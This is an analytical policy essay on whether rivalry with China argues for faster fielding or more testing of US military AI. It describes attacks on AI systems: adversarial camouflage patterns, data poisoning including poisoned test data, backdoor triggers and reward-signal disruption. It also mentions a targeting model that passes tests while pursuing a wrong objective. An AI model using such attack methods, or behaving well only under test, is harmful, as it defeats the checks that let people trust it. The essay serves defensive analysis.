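# Enemy exploitation of poorly tested military AI as a reason for more testing under rivalry

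## The two arguments about testing and competition with China

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to pick out targets in video, steer drones, sort intelligence and help staffs plan operations. Before troops receive a new system, the military normally runs trials and analysis, known as test and evaluation, to find out whether it works and where it fails. People in the United States disagree about how much test and evaluation AI needs, and competition with China has become central to the dispute.

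People cite competition with China as a reason both to field military AI faster and to test it more. The speed argument is that competition makes delay more harmful than the flaws that testing would find, so the United States should field AI early and repair it in use. The exploitation argument is that a capable rival will search American AI for weaknesses and attack them, so competition makes more testing necessary.

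### The speed argument

The Department of War (2026), which the Trump administration renamed from the Department of Defense, made the strongest official version of the speed argument. In a memorandum of 9 January, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, told senior commanders and officials that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future and that "speed wins". He wrote that they had to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how closely a model's behavior matches what its users want.

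Hegseth backed the principle with orders. The Chief Digital and AI Office, which leads AI adoption across the department, must arrange with vendors to deploy the newest models within 30 days of their public release, and buyers must treat that speed as a primary criterion. He lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" to fast fielding, alongside contracting, hiring and security approvals for software. A new Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. He also directs officials to weigh risks as if the country were at war.

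There is a serious case behind the slogan. Commercial models improve so quickly that a model tested for a year is a year out of date when troops receive it. Hegseth adds that newer models are also more robust, and if he is right, the delay leaves troops with a less reliable model as well as a less capable one. Teams that give software to operators and hear back within days also learn things they might never have learned on a test range. Hegseth wants these teams to push updates "faster than the enemy can adapt". On this view, protection comes from a short update cycle, the time between noticing that an enemy has defeated a system and having a fix in use. Current wars offer the best evidence on whether fast updates can replace testing.

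Two of the memorandum's seven showcase projects even resemble testing against an enemy. In Swarm Forge, combat units and technology firms try out ways of fighting with and against AI. Ender's Foundry is meant to build simulations that keep American forces ahead of AI-equipped opponents. Hegseth seems to object specifically to requiring that a system pass tests before anyone may use it.

The Pentagon's own testers, in the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, share part of Hegseth's outlook, though he cut the office's staff in 2025. In a presentation on emerging technologies, the office predicted that the advantage in future conflicts would go to whichever side could fix and improve its software most rapidly and reliably (DOT&E, 2024). Hegseth's memorandum is mostly about speed, but reliability is hard to establish without testing.

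Some critics reject the premise of a race. The AI Now Institute's *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* argues that an unsubstantiated story about an arms race is used to justify rushing untested military AI into use. Hegseth can answer these critics by pointing to China. The argument that enemies could exploit poorly tested AI is harder for him to answer, because its proponents accept that there is a race.

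### The exploitation argument and its history

Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, from 2018 to 2020. He warned at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, that it was "risky" to field AI as fast as possible for fear of losing to China. He said systems would turn out not to work as intended on the battlefield, and "the adversary always gets a vote". Shaun Waterman reported the remarks in *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, published in Air & Space Forces Magazine in April 2025, nine months before Hegseth's memorandum.

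Shanahan expected updates to AI in hours and days rather than months and years, and said that without them the enemy would corrupt a system until it was worse than having no AI. He asked whether combat units could have their own qualified testers, so that not every update had to go back to a central facility during a war. He and Hegseth largely agree about the pace of updates but disagree about whether testing should accompany each one.

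The exploitation argument predates 2025, and for most of its history it has appeared alongside worries about accidents. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, wrote in CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018) that technological superiority is not the same as security, and that complex, opaque new technologies would produce "accidents, emergent effects, and sabotage". Only sabotage requires an enemy, and Danzig focused more on accidents. His lasting contribution to the exploitation argument is his claim that the work of controlling a technology should be done at the design stage, because the insecurity of digital networks had shown that regaining control after becoming dependent on a technology is extremely costly and perhaps impossible.

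Michèle Flournoy, a former under secretary of defense, came closer to Shanahan's version in October 2020, even in her wording. "The adversary gets a vote", she told an online audience at Georgetown University, and adversaries would try to poison data and make systems malfunction. She called for investment in red teams, which attack their own side's systems as an enemy would to find weaknesses, according to CSET's *Defense Department Must Modernize to Support Artificial Intelligence Development*. She was speaking at the launch of *Building Trust Through Testing*, a report in which she, Chefitz and Haines also argued that good testing raises trust in AI and so speeds up its deployment.

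The following year, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress had set up, gave the threat its fullest official treatment. *Emerging Threats in the AI Era*, a chapter of NSCAI's final report, described AI systems as a new target and noted that attackers were already striking commercial ones. With rare exceptions, engineers had protected AI only as an afterthought. In a survey that the commission cited, three of 28 organisations had the right tools to secure their models. The commission asked for dedicated red teams, and its *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems* borrowed a principle from an international engineering standard that a system needs stronger assurance, meaning grounds for confidence in it, the more one depends on it. At the same time, much of the report urged the armed forces to adopt AI faster.

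Paul Scharre, a researcher at CNAS, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* (2019) that the real danger for each country was the perception of a race, rather than falling behind, because that perception would prompt everyone to rush out unsafe systems. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), he called this a "race to the bottom" on safety. His examples are nearly all accidents, and his chief fear is unintended escalation. But he also notes that today's AI is insecure as well as unreliable, and that rigorous testing is a strength in the long run even if it causes delays in the short run.

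More recent statements come from groups with different politics. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* warns that accelerating without safeguards could expose vulnerabilities to adversaries, and names China as the competitor. *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security* (2026), from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by veterans of the first Trump administration, makes a civilian version of Flournoy's claim. It argues that government offices are slow to use AI agents because they have legitimate fears about attacks, so strong security standards would speed adoption. The exploitation argument therefore has broad support, but that support consists largely of the judgement of experienced people, and the evidence has to come from other sources.

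### What testing consists of

American weapons go through two main kinds of test. In developmental testing, engineers and government test teams measure whether a system's parts and the whole work as designed while it is still being developed. In operational testing, ordinary users operate the system in realistic conditions, including a simulated enemy. Under the rules summarised in the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.89, Test and Evaluation* (2023), the cybersecurity part of an operational test must involve representative users and a representative environment, which can include help desks, network defenders and cyber threats. An image-recognition model might pass developmental testing on a laboratory computer but fail operational testing because tired soldiers misread its display, or because someone playing the enemy draped netting over the tanks.

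The rules specific to AI are recent. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires testers to keep a set of test data that developers never see and that includes unfamiliar cases, so that a model cannot pass because it was trained on the test data. Tests of a system's resistance to attack must include data poisoning and evasion (the official term for deceiving a model into producing wrong results).

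As issued in December 2024, the manual excluded generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images, until suitable test procedures matured. Most of the newest commercial models are of that kind, so the Pentagon's most specific rules for testing AI against an enemy did not cover the systems that Hegseth wants in use within 30 days. The Barrier Removal Board cannot waive operational testing of major weapons, which Congress requires by law, but it could apparently waive the manual's instruction to try poisoning and evasion, which is departmental policy.

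Even with more testing, many AI components could not be tested completely. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) concedes that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for them. Test results are hard to generalise because small changes in input can alter a model's output, its inner workings are opaque, and developers change the system so often that last month's result may not apply to this month's version. Suitable benchmarks, which score models on standard tasks, are also scarce. In CSIS's *The Pentagon's AI Problem Isn't Algorithms, It's Evaluation*, Jensen and Atalan found that the yearly number of studies benchmarking language models rose from 54 in 2022 to 8,208 in 2025, but only about 2 percent concerned defence, and most of those covered text-based cyberattacks and biosecurity.

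### How an enemy makes an AI system fail

A countermeasure is any device or tactic that an enemy uses to make a system fail or lose value. Three old countermeasures matter a great deal for AI. Jamming overwhelms a signal or sensor with noise. For example, a transmitter near the front blocks a drone's control link and the pilot's screen goes blank. Spoofing feeds a receiver a false signal that it processes as real, as when counterfeit satellite-navigation signals make a drone calculate its position as several miles from where it is. A decoy is a false target that draws attention or fire away from a real one, such as an inflatable rocket launcher in a field. All three work against equipment without AI, and armies have decades of experience testing for them.

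Adversarial examples and data poisoning are newer, and depend on how AI models learn. An adversarial example is an input with changes that an attacker has calculated to make a model misread it. The Cipher Brief's *Counter AI May Be the Most Important AI Battlefront* gives the example of an enemy putting a particular pattern on its vehicles so that a reconnaissance drone's vision system classifies them as civilian infrastructure. Data poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from so that the model later fails in a way the attacker has chosen. An enemy might add photographs of its missile launchers, labelled as lorries, to public image collections and wait for a contractor to train a model on them. The Pentagon's definition also covers data used for testing, which implies that an attacker could corrupt the test data so that a poisoned model passes.

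Experts differ on which route an enemy would favour. A National Academies committee that studied AI testing for the US Air Force in 2023 judged that the most likely risks come through cyber access to the training data, the model or its software. An enemy needs no such access to use the pattern on the vehicles. Testers who expect cyber attacks will examine networks and suppliers, but they need cameras, paint and an outdoor range to test for attacks like the pattern.

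The exploitation argument concerns only failures that an enemy causes, which much of the literature mixes with accidents. Scharre recounts how managers of the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft with tilting rotors, ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect under schedule pressure. In April 2000 that effect caused a crash that killed 19 people, with no enemy involved. AI can also fail without enemy action. CNAS (2026) describes the possibility of a targeting system that has learned the wrong objective but behaves correctly in every test, because the right and wrong objectives coincide there, and then behaves wrongly once deployed.

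The difference between accidents and enemy exploitation affects what testers look for and what rivalry implies. A fault that appears once in ten thousand ordinary images may be tolerable as an accident, but an enemy who discovers what triggers it can present the trigger every time. The two problems overlap somewhat, since an enemy may also exploit an innocent flaw, for example by attacking in snow after learning that snow confuses a sensor. But a stronger China does not by itself make an American aircraft more prone to stall. If accidents were the only concern, competition would make delay more dangerous while the technical benefit of testing stayed about the same, because rivalry can make testing more valuable only through the enemy's search for flaws.

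### The premises

Put as a chain of reasoning, the exploitation argument has four premises:

1. Rivals invest in countermeasures against AI.
2. Poorly tested AI has flaws that those rivals can find and use.
3. Testing finds enough of those flaws before the rivals do.
4. The loss that testing avoids exceeds the cost of the delay it causes.

The most important evidence on the first premise is the documents and exercises of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, whose writings include a doctrine of attacking AI. Past wars also show how regularly armies have answered a new weapon with a countermeasure. The evidence on the second premise comes from laboratory experiments, outdoor trials and current wars. All three are needed because an attack that works on a computer may not work with dust, distance and a moving camera. The third premise depends on what test programmes and red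 teams have caught and what they have missed. The evidence on the fourth comes from formal models of rivalry, the consequences of being late or wrong in war, and studies of people who rely on automation, since a failure does more damage when users have stopped checking the machine.

Hegseth could accept the first two premises and keep his conclusion, since his promise to update faster than the enemy adapts assumes that the enemy will adapt. The disagreement is over the third and fourth premises.

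The Pentagon's guidebook partly supports him on the third point. If nobody can test a model exhaustively, a rival with time and talent may find a flaw that the testers missed. But the premise does not require testers to find every flaw, or even to fix the ones they find. A commander who knows that a drone's vision system fails against a certain camouflage can send a human scout instead. That knowledge is useful even when the flaw can't be fixed, though less so if the enemy has many other flaws to exploit.

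The fourth premise is the hardest to judge, partly because "more testing" can mean different things. It can mean testing for longer before fielding, red-teaming harder in the same amount of time, or continuing checks after troops have the system. Josh Wallin's *Safe and Effective* (CNAS, 2025), launched at the event where Shanahan gave his warning, recommends giving testers shared simulation tools, possibly including common models of enemy threats, and involving operators early, when errors are cheapest to correct. These measures might add little delay.

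Flournoy and her colleagues go further and expect testing to save time. Wallin describes a case that partly supports them. An AI dogfighting program from DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, had easily beaten a human pilot in simulation. When engineers put it in a real aircraft, the safety pilots kept switching it off, often because of the manoeuvres that had excited its developers. Earlier trials with pilots might have prevented this setback. But this is one case from a research project, and it concerns whether pilots trusted their own side's AI rather than whether an enemy could exploit it.

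Neither Hegseth's memorandum nor Shanahan's reported remarks include an estimate of the harm from exploitation or the harm from delay. Which is greater probably depends on the kind of test. A three-week red-team exercise would fit within Hegseth's 30 days, but the multi-stage testing that Shanahan remembers from older military software, which was upgraded every couple of years, would not.

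## Theory: when rivalry should raise the amount of testing

Reasoning alone can show how the harm from exploitation and the harm from delay combine, and which facts would make rivalry a reason for more testing, but it can't show how large either harm is.

### Chance failure and chosen failure

Testers often express an AI system's reliability as an error rate. Suppose a drone's vision system misidentifies vehicles in 1% of test scenes. If the drone encounters scenes at random, a unit should expect about ten mistakes in 1,000 identifications, and a commander can plan for that many. But suppose nearly all the mistakes occur when a vehicle is under netting with a certain weave. An enemy who learns this can hang that netting over every launcher it wants to hide. The system would then miss most of those launchers, even though it would still score 99% on the original test scenes.

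Suppose the enemy controls half of the scenes the drone meets, the netting makes the system fail in 80% of those, and the system fails on 1% of the rest. The overall failure rate is 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 1%, or 40.5%. If engineers cut the 1% error rate to 0.1%, the total falls only to 40.05%, so work that makes a system more accurate on everyday scenes may do almost nothing to protect it against an enemy.

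To exploit a failure, however, the enemy must discover what triggers it, reproduce the trigger in the field, and do so for less than the hidden launchers are worth. A system that fails when low sun strikes a wet road is of little use to an enemy who can't create those conditions. A 1% error rate can therefore be nearly harmless or ruinous, and testers can't tell which until they know what the failures have in common.

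The difference also affects where testers should look. In *Nature plays with dice*, Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009) worked out how to divide a limited protection budget among sites. They found that the best policy against chance events is to spend where the money has the most effect, while the best policy against a deliberate attacker is to spread the money to reduce the possible damage at the most vulnerable sites. By analogy, testers worried about accidents should concentrate on common scenes, while those worried about China should look for the worst failure an enemy could trigger, however rarely it would occur by chance.

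### Common-mode failure

A trick is more useful to an enemy when it works on many machines. If 100 drones each have an independent 1% chance of failing on a mission, the commander should expect about one failure, and the chance of more than five is below one in a thousand. If all 100 run the same model and meet the same conditions, the average could still be one failure per mission, but with a 1% chance that every drone fails.

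Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which one flaw or event disables every copy of a system at once. In his CNAS report *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre illustrates it with the Fukushima nuclear plant, where the 2011 tsunami topped the flood walls and knocked out 12 of 13 backup generators. He points out that soldiers have some natural protection against it, because thousands of people are very unlikely to make the same mistake in the same way.

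Scharre's main concern is fleets of weapons that attack the wrong targets by accident. A deliberate enemy also has a reason to look for a flaw that the whole fleet shares. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) studies banks whose AI agents all run on one underlying model, and shows that the shared model leaves a risk that remains however many agents are added. If an attack costs the same whatever the size of the fleet, but the enemy gains more from attacking a larger one, then a larger fleet is also a better target. The paper's parameters are illustrative and its subject is finance, but the logic applies to drones. Spending a million dollars to discover a trick is a poor investment if it works against only ten drones, but an excellent one if it works against ten thousand.

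An obvious remedy is to run several different models, but they may be more alike than they look. Engineers often train small models to imitate large ones, and *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) warns that every model trained this way could inherit exploitable defects. Even models developed by separate companies may share vulnerabilities, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, because they seem to process information in similar ways. Testers who use AI have the same problem. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that if the models that build, defend and test a system all learned from the same data, poisoning that data could corrupt all three. However, *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) suggests that, in software, simply instructing AI systems to vary their work might be enough to reduce common-mode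 failures.

Uniformity does have one benefit, because a single update can repair every drone when they all run the same model. This supports the speed argument.

### A model of the decision

A small model shows how these considerations combine. Suppose a commander can field an AI system now or test it first. Let q be the chance that the rival exploits a flaw in the untested system, and L the loss if it does. Let d be the share of that risk that testing would remove. Testing takes t months, and each month without the system costs c. Testing first is better when

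q × d × L > c × t.

The left side is the expected loss that testing avoids, and the right side is the loss caused by the delay. L and c must be in the same unit, such as money, lives or a measure of military advantage. The numbers below are assumptions chosen to show how the answer changes. In every case, testing takes six months and removes 60% of the risk.

| Situation | q | L | c | Loss avoided by testing | Cost of delay | Better choice |
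|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak rival | 0.1 | 100 | 2 | 6 | 12 | Field now |
| Capable rival | 0.5 | 100 | 2 | 30 | 12 | Test first |
| Capable rival, costly delay | 0.5 | 100 | 6 | 30 | 36 | Field now |
| Capable rival, fast repair | 0.5 | 30 | 2 | 9 | 12 | Field now |

The exploitation argument is right when only the rival's skill at finding flaws changes. As q rises from 0.1 to 0.5, testing replaces fielding as the better choice. But a capable rival may also be fielding good weapons, so that each month without the system does more harm. If c rises from 2 to 6, the loss from delay reaches 36 and fielding is again the better choice. The rapid updates Hegseth promises would reduce L. If engineers repair a flaw so quickly that the enemy inflicts only 30% of the original loss, testing avoids a loss of 9, which is less than the original 12 lost through delay.

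Rivalry raises both sides of the inequality, so whether it favours testing is an empirical question. Dividing both sides by d × c shows that testing first is better when q × L / c exceeds t / d. The ratio t / d depends on how slow and how effective the testers are, and has little to do with China. Rivalry therefore strengthens the case for testing whenever it raises the expected loss from exploitation, q × L, by a larger factor than it raises the monthly loss from delay, c.

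The case for testing can become stronger without justifying a six-month test. With a weak rival, q × L / c is 5. With a capable rival and harmful delay, it is about 8.3, still below the 10 needed to justify six months of testing. A shorter test might be justified, though. Suppose each month of testing removes 14% of the remaining risk, or about 60% over six months. Against the capable rival, the first month of testing avoids a loss of 7, the second about 6 and the third about 5, while each month of delay causes a loss of 6. It would be worthwhile to test for a month or two and then stop. Against the weak rival, no testing would be worthwhile, because even the first month avoids a loss of only 1.4 and causes a loss of 2. On these numbers, rivalry is a reason both to test more than before and to refuse a six-month delay. Much of the public argument leaves out this possibility by treating the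 choice as testing or speed.

The harm also depends on when war begins. A six-month delay does most of its harm if war breaks out during those six months, whereas a flaw can do harm whenever war comes, as long as the flaw is still there. If war were equally likely to begin in any month of a five-year period, the delay would leave troops without the system in one case out of ten. Hegseth's instruction to weigh risks as if the country were at war in effect sets c at its wartime value. He could reply that no AI model will stay in use for five years, so its flaws will disappear when it is replaced. That reply is weaker if new models inherit the old ones' flaws.

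### Models of technology races

In the best-known formal work on AI competition, competitors take fewer precautions as rivalry grows, which seems to contradict the exploitation argument. An influential early example is Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), a technical report from the Future of Humanity Institute.

In the model, n teams race to build a powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e and a disaster at 0. Enmity, e, is 0 if a team doesn't care who wins and 1 if it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

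In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning rather than losing to a rival is worth se, so the cut raises the team's expected payoff by εse/μ. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and the cut makes those wins riskier, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en). If that value is above 1, the team chooses full safety.

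With two teams, μ = 1 and maximum enmity, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5 and half of all races end in disaster. If enmity falls to 0.5, both teams choose full safety. Five teams at maximum enmity each choose a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. Armstrong and colleagues also found that danger is lowest when the teams know nothing about capabilities, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a strong reason to choose a lower safety level.

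Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, adapted the model to two states that are building a dangerous military technology. The stronger performer does not always win. A parameter called decisiveness, m, sets how much a lead in performance raises a state's chance of winning. The leader's odds of victory are e^(mk) to 1, where k is the size of the lead and e here is the mathematical constant. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins about 52% of the time when m is 1 and more than 99% of the time when m is 50. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety can then determine who wins. They also found that openness about capabilities makes a race safer overall, unless the race is highly decisive. States that discover they are far apart compete less, but states that discover they are close cut safety drastically.

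Neither model includes an enemy who exploits flaws. The chance of disaster depends on how careful the builders were, and a rival matters only because it might finish first. Rivalry therefore raises c and leaves q unchanged, so it can only count against testing. The rival's interest in these models is also the opposite of what the exploitation argument assumes. Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that a disaster harms every state equally, so a state that has lost the race hopes the winner's technology is safe. By contrast, a state facing American drones in a war hopes they have flaws and pays people to find them.

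Other race models come closer to the exploitation argument but don't include it. In *To regulate or not* (2019), the harm from cutting corners falls only on the developer who cut them, as it would if an enemy attacked that developer's system. But the setback is random, and its probability depends on how often the developer ignored precautions, whatever the rivals do. If that probability also rose with a rival's effort to cause setbacks, the model would include the argument. Recent work has mostly addressed other questions. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms face a common risk of disaster and decide how fast to advance. A low risk allows them to race forever and a high risk rules out racing, but again nobody is trying to cause the disaster.

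These models do help predict what competitors are likely to do. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that volunteers who were behind in a simplified AI race were more likely to choose unsafe development. Armed forces that believe they are losing may likewise skip tests even when testing would help them. The race models also imply a different remedy, which is an agreement between rivals, because each side gains from the other's caution when a disaster would hurt everyone. If the danger is exploitation by an enemy, a state has reason to test its own systems even without an agreement.

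### Games between attackers and defenders

Security researchers have built models that include an enemy who looks for flaws, and their work shows that the main weakness of the simple inequality is its fixed value of q. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, explain that the probability of an attack depends on what the attacker knows, including what it learns after the defender has made plans.

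In their example, an attacker can choose plan A, which has a 30% chance of success, or plan B, which has a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, cutting the deaths to 100,000, or lightly against both, cutting them to 200,000. Under conventional analysis, the defender expects plan B and spends the whole budget on stopping it. But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work. The attacker then has a 40% chance of learning that B will fail, in which case it switches to A. Protecting against B alone now saves 540,000 lives in expectation, compared with 576,000 for protecting lightly against both.

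An enemy can do similar research on an AI system. If testers fix the flaw the enemy was most likely to use, it may find another, so testing removes less of the risk than the number of repaired flaws suggests. Brown and Cox also note that patient attackers succeed more often because they wait for good conditions. A rival that discovers a flaw in peacetime might wait until the first day of a war to exploit it, which would make L larger. The enemy can also use test results to learn which weaknesses remain. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) suggests that even revealing whether a model has defences could make attacks on it more effective.

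The published model closest to the inequality is Majumdar and Chavan's *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026). In a Stackelberg game one player commits to a plan and the other responds after seeing it. Here the defender first buys two things: testing, which finds flaws before the attacker does, and repair, which ends an attack that has succeeded. The attacker then decides how hard to search. If it searches at all, the probability that it gets in is

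1 − √(mμ/θ).

In this formula, m and μ take new meanings: m is the rate at which testing finds flaws, and μ is the rate at which they are repaired. The quantity θ rises with the value of an exploit to the attacker and the attacker's skill at searching for flaws, and falls as searching becomes more expensive. If m and μ are both 1 and θ is 4, the attacker gets in 50% of the time. Doubling the target's value to the attacker doubles θ and raises that figure to about 65%. The attacker gives up once mμ reaches θ.

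The formula strengthens the speed argument in one respect. Fast repair limits the damage from an attack and also makes an attack less likely, because an exploit that will soon stop working is less worth looking for. When Majumdar and Chavan made searching very cheap for the attacker, the best plan bought no extra testing and spent everything on repair. The expected time under attack was 0.30 units, compared with 0.79 under a plan that could buy only testing. Paint and netting are cheap too, so this result could matter for armies. But the model includes the money spent on testing and leaves out the harm from waiting, so it can't settle whether troops should wait for a tested system.

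*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) does include a loss from delay. In its game, an AI company decides how long to let defenders of ordinary software use a new model before attackers can get it. As the inequality would suggest, the best delay shrinks as the loss from each week of waiting grows. The paper also shows why repair can be slow. An attacker needs only a working exploit, while a defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it, release it and wait for users to install it, which takes about nine weeks for full coverage in the paper's calibration. The estimates of how fast each side works come from a panel of language models playing security experts, so the exact figures deserve little weight. The delay in the game is also less harmful to defenders than a military one, because they have the new model while attackers wait, whereas testing a military system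 keeps it from the defender's own troops.

The case for repair also depends on Majumdar and Chavan's assumption that harm grows with the time an exploit remains usable. That assumption fits a decoy that wastes a few missiles a day until someone updates the software, but not a trick that blinds a fleet's sensors for the hour in which an enemy sinks the ships. Nagaraj and Lee prove that neither detection nor later correction can substitute for prevention when harm is irreversible and no review can stop the harmful action in time. In such cases, the cut from 100 to 30 would disappear from the inequality, and with q at 0.5 and c at 2, testing would again be the better choice.

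Fast repair also needs some testing, because an update that fixes one flaw may reopen another. Majumdar and Chavan prove that a defender will eventually fix every flaw in a finite set if each flaw has some chance of being found in every round, repairs work, and no update undoes an earlier repair. If the set of possible attacks keeps growing, the system may always be vulnerable to some attack. To keep old repairs in place, Majumdar and Chavan propose checking each update against a growing collection of known attacks and against harmless inputs that the system must still accept. These checks could probably run in hours if they were mostly automated, which would suit Hegseth's timetable and Shanahan's wish for testers in combat units.

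## What Chinese documents and exercises show about attacking AI

Officers and academics in China's PLA have written openly for years about how to make other countries' military AI fail. *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025), published in Defense One, collects much of this writing. It describes "counter-AI warfare", in which the PLA treats an opponent's AI as a set of targets and teaches troops to attack the model as well as the soldiers who use it.

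### Data, algorithms and computing power

In May 2025, a series on "intelligentized" warfare in *PLA Daily*, the armed forces' official newspaper, recommended attacking three parts of an enemy's AI at once: data, algorithms and computing power. "Intelligentized" is the PLA's word for war in which AI manages information and automates weapons.

Attacks on data change what the AI takes in. A crew can coat a vehicle, or fit it with emitters, so that its radar, heat and visual signatures resemble those of another type of vehicle. PLA writers also suggest imitating the other vehicle's engine vibration. Other attacks on data include data poisoning and feeding an opponent junk information.

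Attacks on algorithms exploit the way a model reaches its decisions, through methods such as feeding it inputs crafted to confuse it or disrupting its "reward" signals. Some AI programs learn by trial and error, with a numerical reward for success. An enemy who can make a useless action look rewarding may keep such a program searching where there is nothing to find. PLA analysts also urge planners to test how enemy algorithms make decisions and then manoeuvre in ways that don't fit the patterns those algorithms have learned. That would be easier in a long war, with many chances to watch how American systems react, than in the first days of one.

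The PLA uses "hard kill" for attacks on computing power that hit a data centre or its communication links with a missile or cyberattack. In a "soft-kill" attack, the enemy floods the area with electromagnetic noise so that computers waste their limited capacity processing it and decisions slow down. This saturation differs from ordinary jamming because it aims to overload the machine that interprets a signal, though one transmitter could conceivably do both.

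In a 2024 study that Singer and Graham cite, PLA researchers used "soft kill" more broadly. Their list includes data pollution, adversarial attacks, "reversal" (probably working backwards from a model's outputs to learn about the model or its data) and backdoors, which make a model misbehave only when the attacker presents a hidden trigger. The list shows that PLA researchers know the main ways of attacking AI, but not that they can carry out any of them against an American model they have never handled.

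### How established the idea is

The idea predates the 2025 series. In January 2019 Li Minghai of the PLA's National Defense University wrote in *PLA Daily* that the emphasis in war was moving from "systems confrontation" to "algorithms competition", as The Washington Times (2019) reported. Chinese specialists also knew about adversarial examples by then. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reviewed 58 journal articles written by PLA officers, defence engineers and academics between 2016 and 2020, and found concern that reliance on AI would leave weapons open to such attacks.

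An early article on the Military Forum page of PLA Daily (2020) contains both sides of the American dispute. It argues that no great power dares to fall behind a rival in AI, so states will take apparently risky steps with immature technology, as in a prisoner's dilemma. It adds that reliability depends on more than design, because war is competitive and breaking into a potential enemy's systems is normal, and that AI algorithms built on big data remain fragile when fed poisoned data. The passage discusses the risks of military AI in general and isn't a plan for attacking the United States, but its reasoning is close to Shanahan's.

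Some of the writing that sounds relevant is about shooting down drones. An article in PLA Daily (2021) on unmanned and "counter-unmanned" operations drew on the 2020 war between Azerbaijan and Armenia and observed that defenders had a fairly wide choice of tools, including traditional air defences. Pei and Shi (2026), of the National Defense University, predicted a "spear and shield" contest between drones and the technology for stopping them, in which "algorithm confrontation" would matter more. Their examples of counter-drone technology are lasers, microwave weapons and interceptors that use AI to find their targets. These sources add little to the case for testing AI, because a laser destroys a drone whether or not anyone has tested the drone's software against deception.

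The three-part concept also extends an existing PLA theory. Under "system destruction warfare", the PLA would paralyse an enemy by striking its sensors, communication networks and command posts rather than by wearing down its whole force. Once AI interprets sensor data and advises commanders, it becomes another target in that system. The PLA's interest in attacking AI is more credible because it follows from what the PLA already plans to do.

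But a set of articles may not amount to "doctrine." Puranen and Kukkola (2025), in *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare?*, note that China has published no strategy devoted to military AI. They also found that Chinese theorists of AI warfare focus heavily on disrupting enemy commanders' thinking, which is a different target from the enemy's software.

Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed more than 100 articles from 2024 and 2025 for RAND, an American research organisation. The main themes were using AI to find and strike targets faster and to improve logistics. The articles discussed AI speeding up the PLA's combat decisions only as a concept, with no concrete applications, and the researchers warn that journals may not reflect what units do. The review covered how the PLA wants to use AI itself,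 so it can't show that the PLA neglects attacks on other countries' AI. It does suggest caution about assuming that units use a technique because a journal describes it.

Russian military writing offers less direct evidence than Chinese writing, which goes further in describing the enemy's AI as something to attack. Puranen and Kukkola studied Russian articles from 2014 to 2024 and found a long-standing preference for asymmetric responses, meaning cheap and surprising ways to exploit an opponent's weaknesses and neutralise its strengths. Attacking an expensive AI system with a cheap trick would fit that preference. However, Russian authors seldom explicitly connect AI with asymmetric response, and they mostly discuss AI as a tool for Russia to manipulate opponents, control robots and speed up command.

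### The exercise at Zhurihe and other drills

Singer and Graham open their article with a night exercise at Zhurihe, a PLA training base in Inner Mongolia. A force called Blue fired a heavy barrage at the artillery of a force called Red and seemed to destroy some of its batteries. When Blue started moving its guns to avoid return fire, the controllers stopped the exercise and revealed that Red had already destroyed more than half of Blue's fire units. The Red commander explained that he had scattered decoy guns over the range, along with what he called "professional stand-ins" that imitated the signatures of units and troops. Blue's sensors and AI-assisted targeting had chosen the fakes, and Blue had revealed its own guns' positions by firing at them.

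Blue therefore wasted its barrage and lost its guns. Testers who recorded each decoy only as one wrong identification would have missed most of the harm.

The exercise is weak evidence about American AI, though. T2COM (2026), the US Army's Transformation and Training Command, explains that the PLA calls its designated enemy force Blue because the PLA grew out of the Red Army. Blue's soldiers and equipment are Chinese. The Red commander had a strong incentive to present his ruse as decisive, and the account omits what Blue's AI did, how many decoys it selected and whether a person checked its choices. The exercise also didn't compare Blue's results with those of human spotters working alone, so nobody can tell whether the AI made Blue easier to fool, harder to fool or had no effect.

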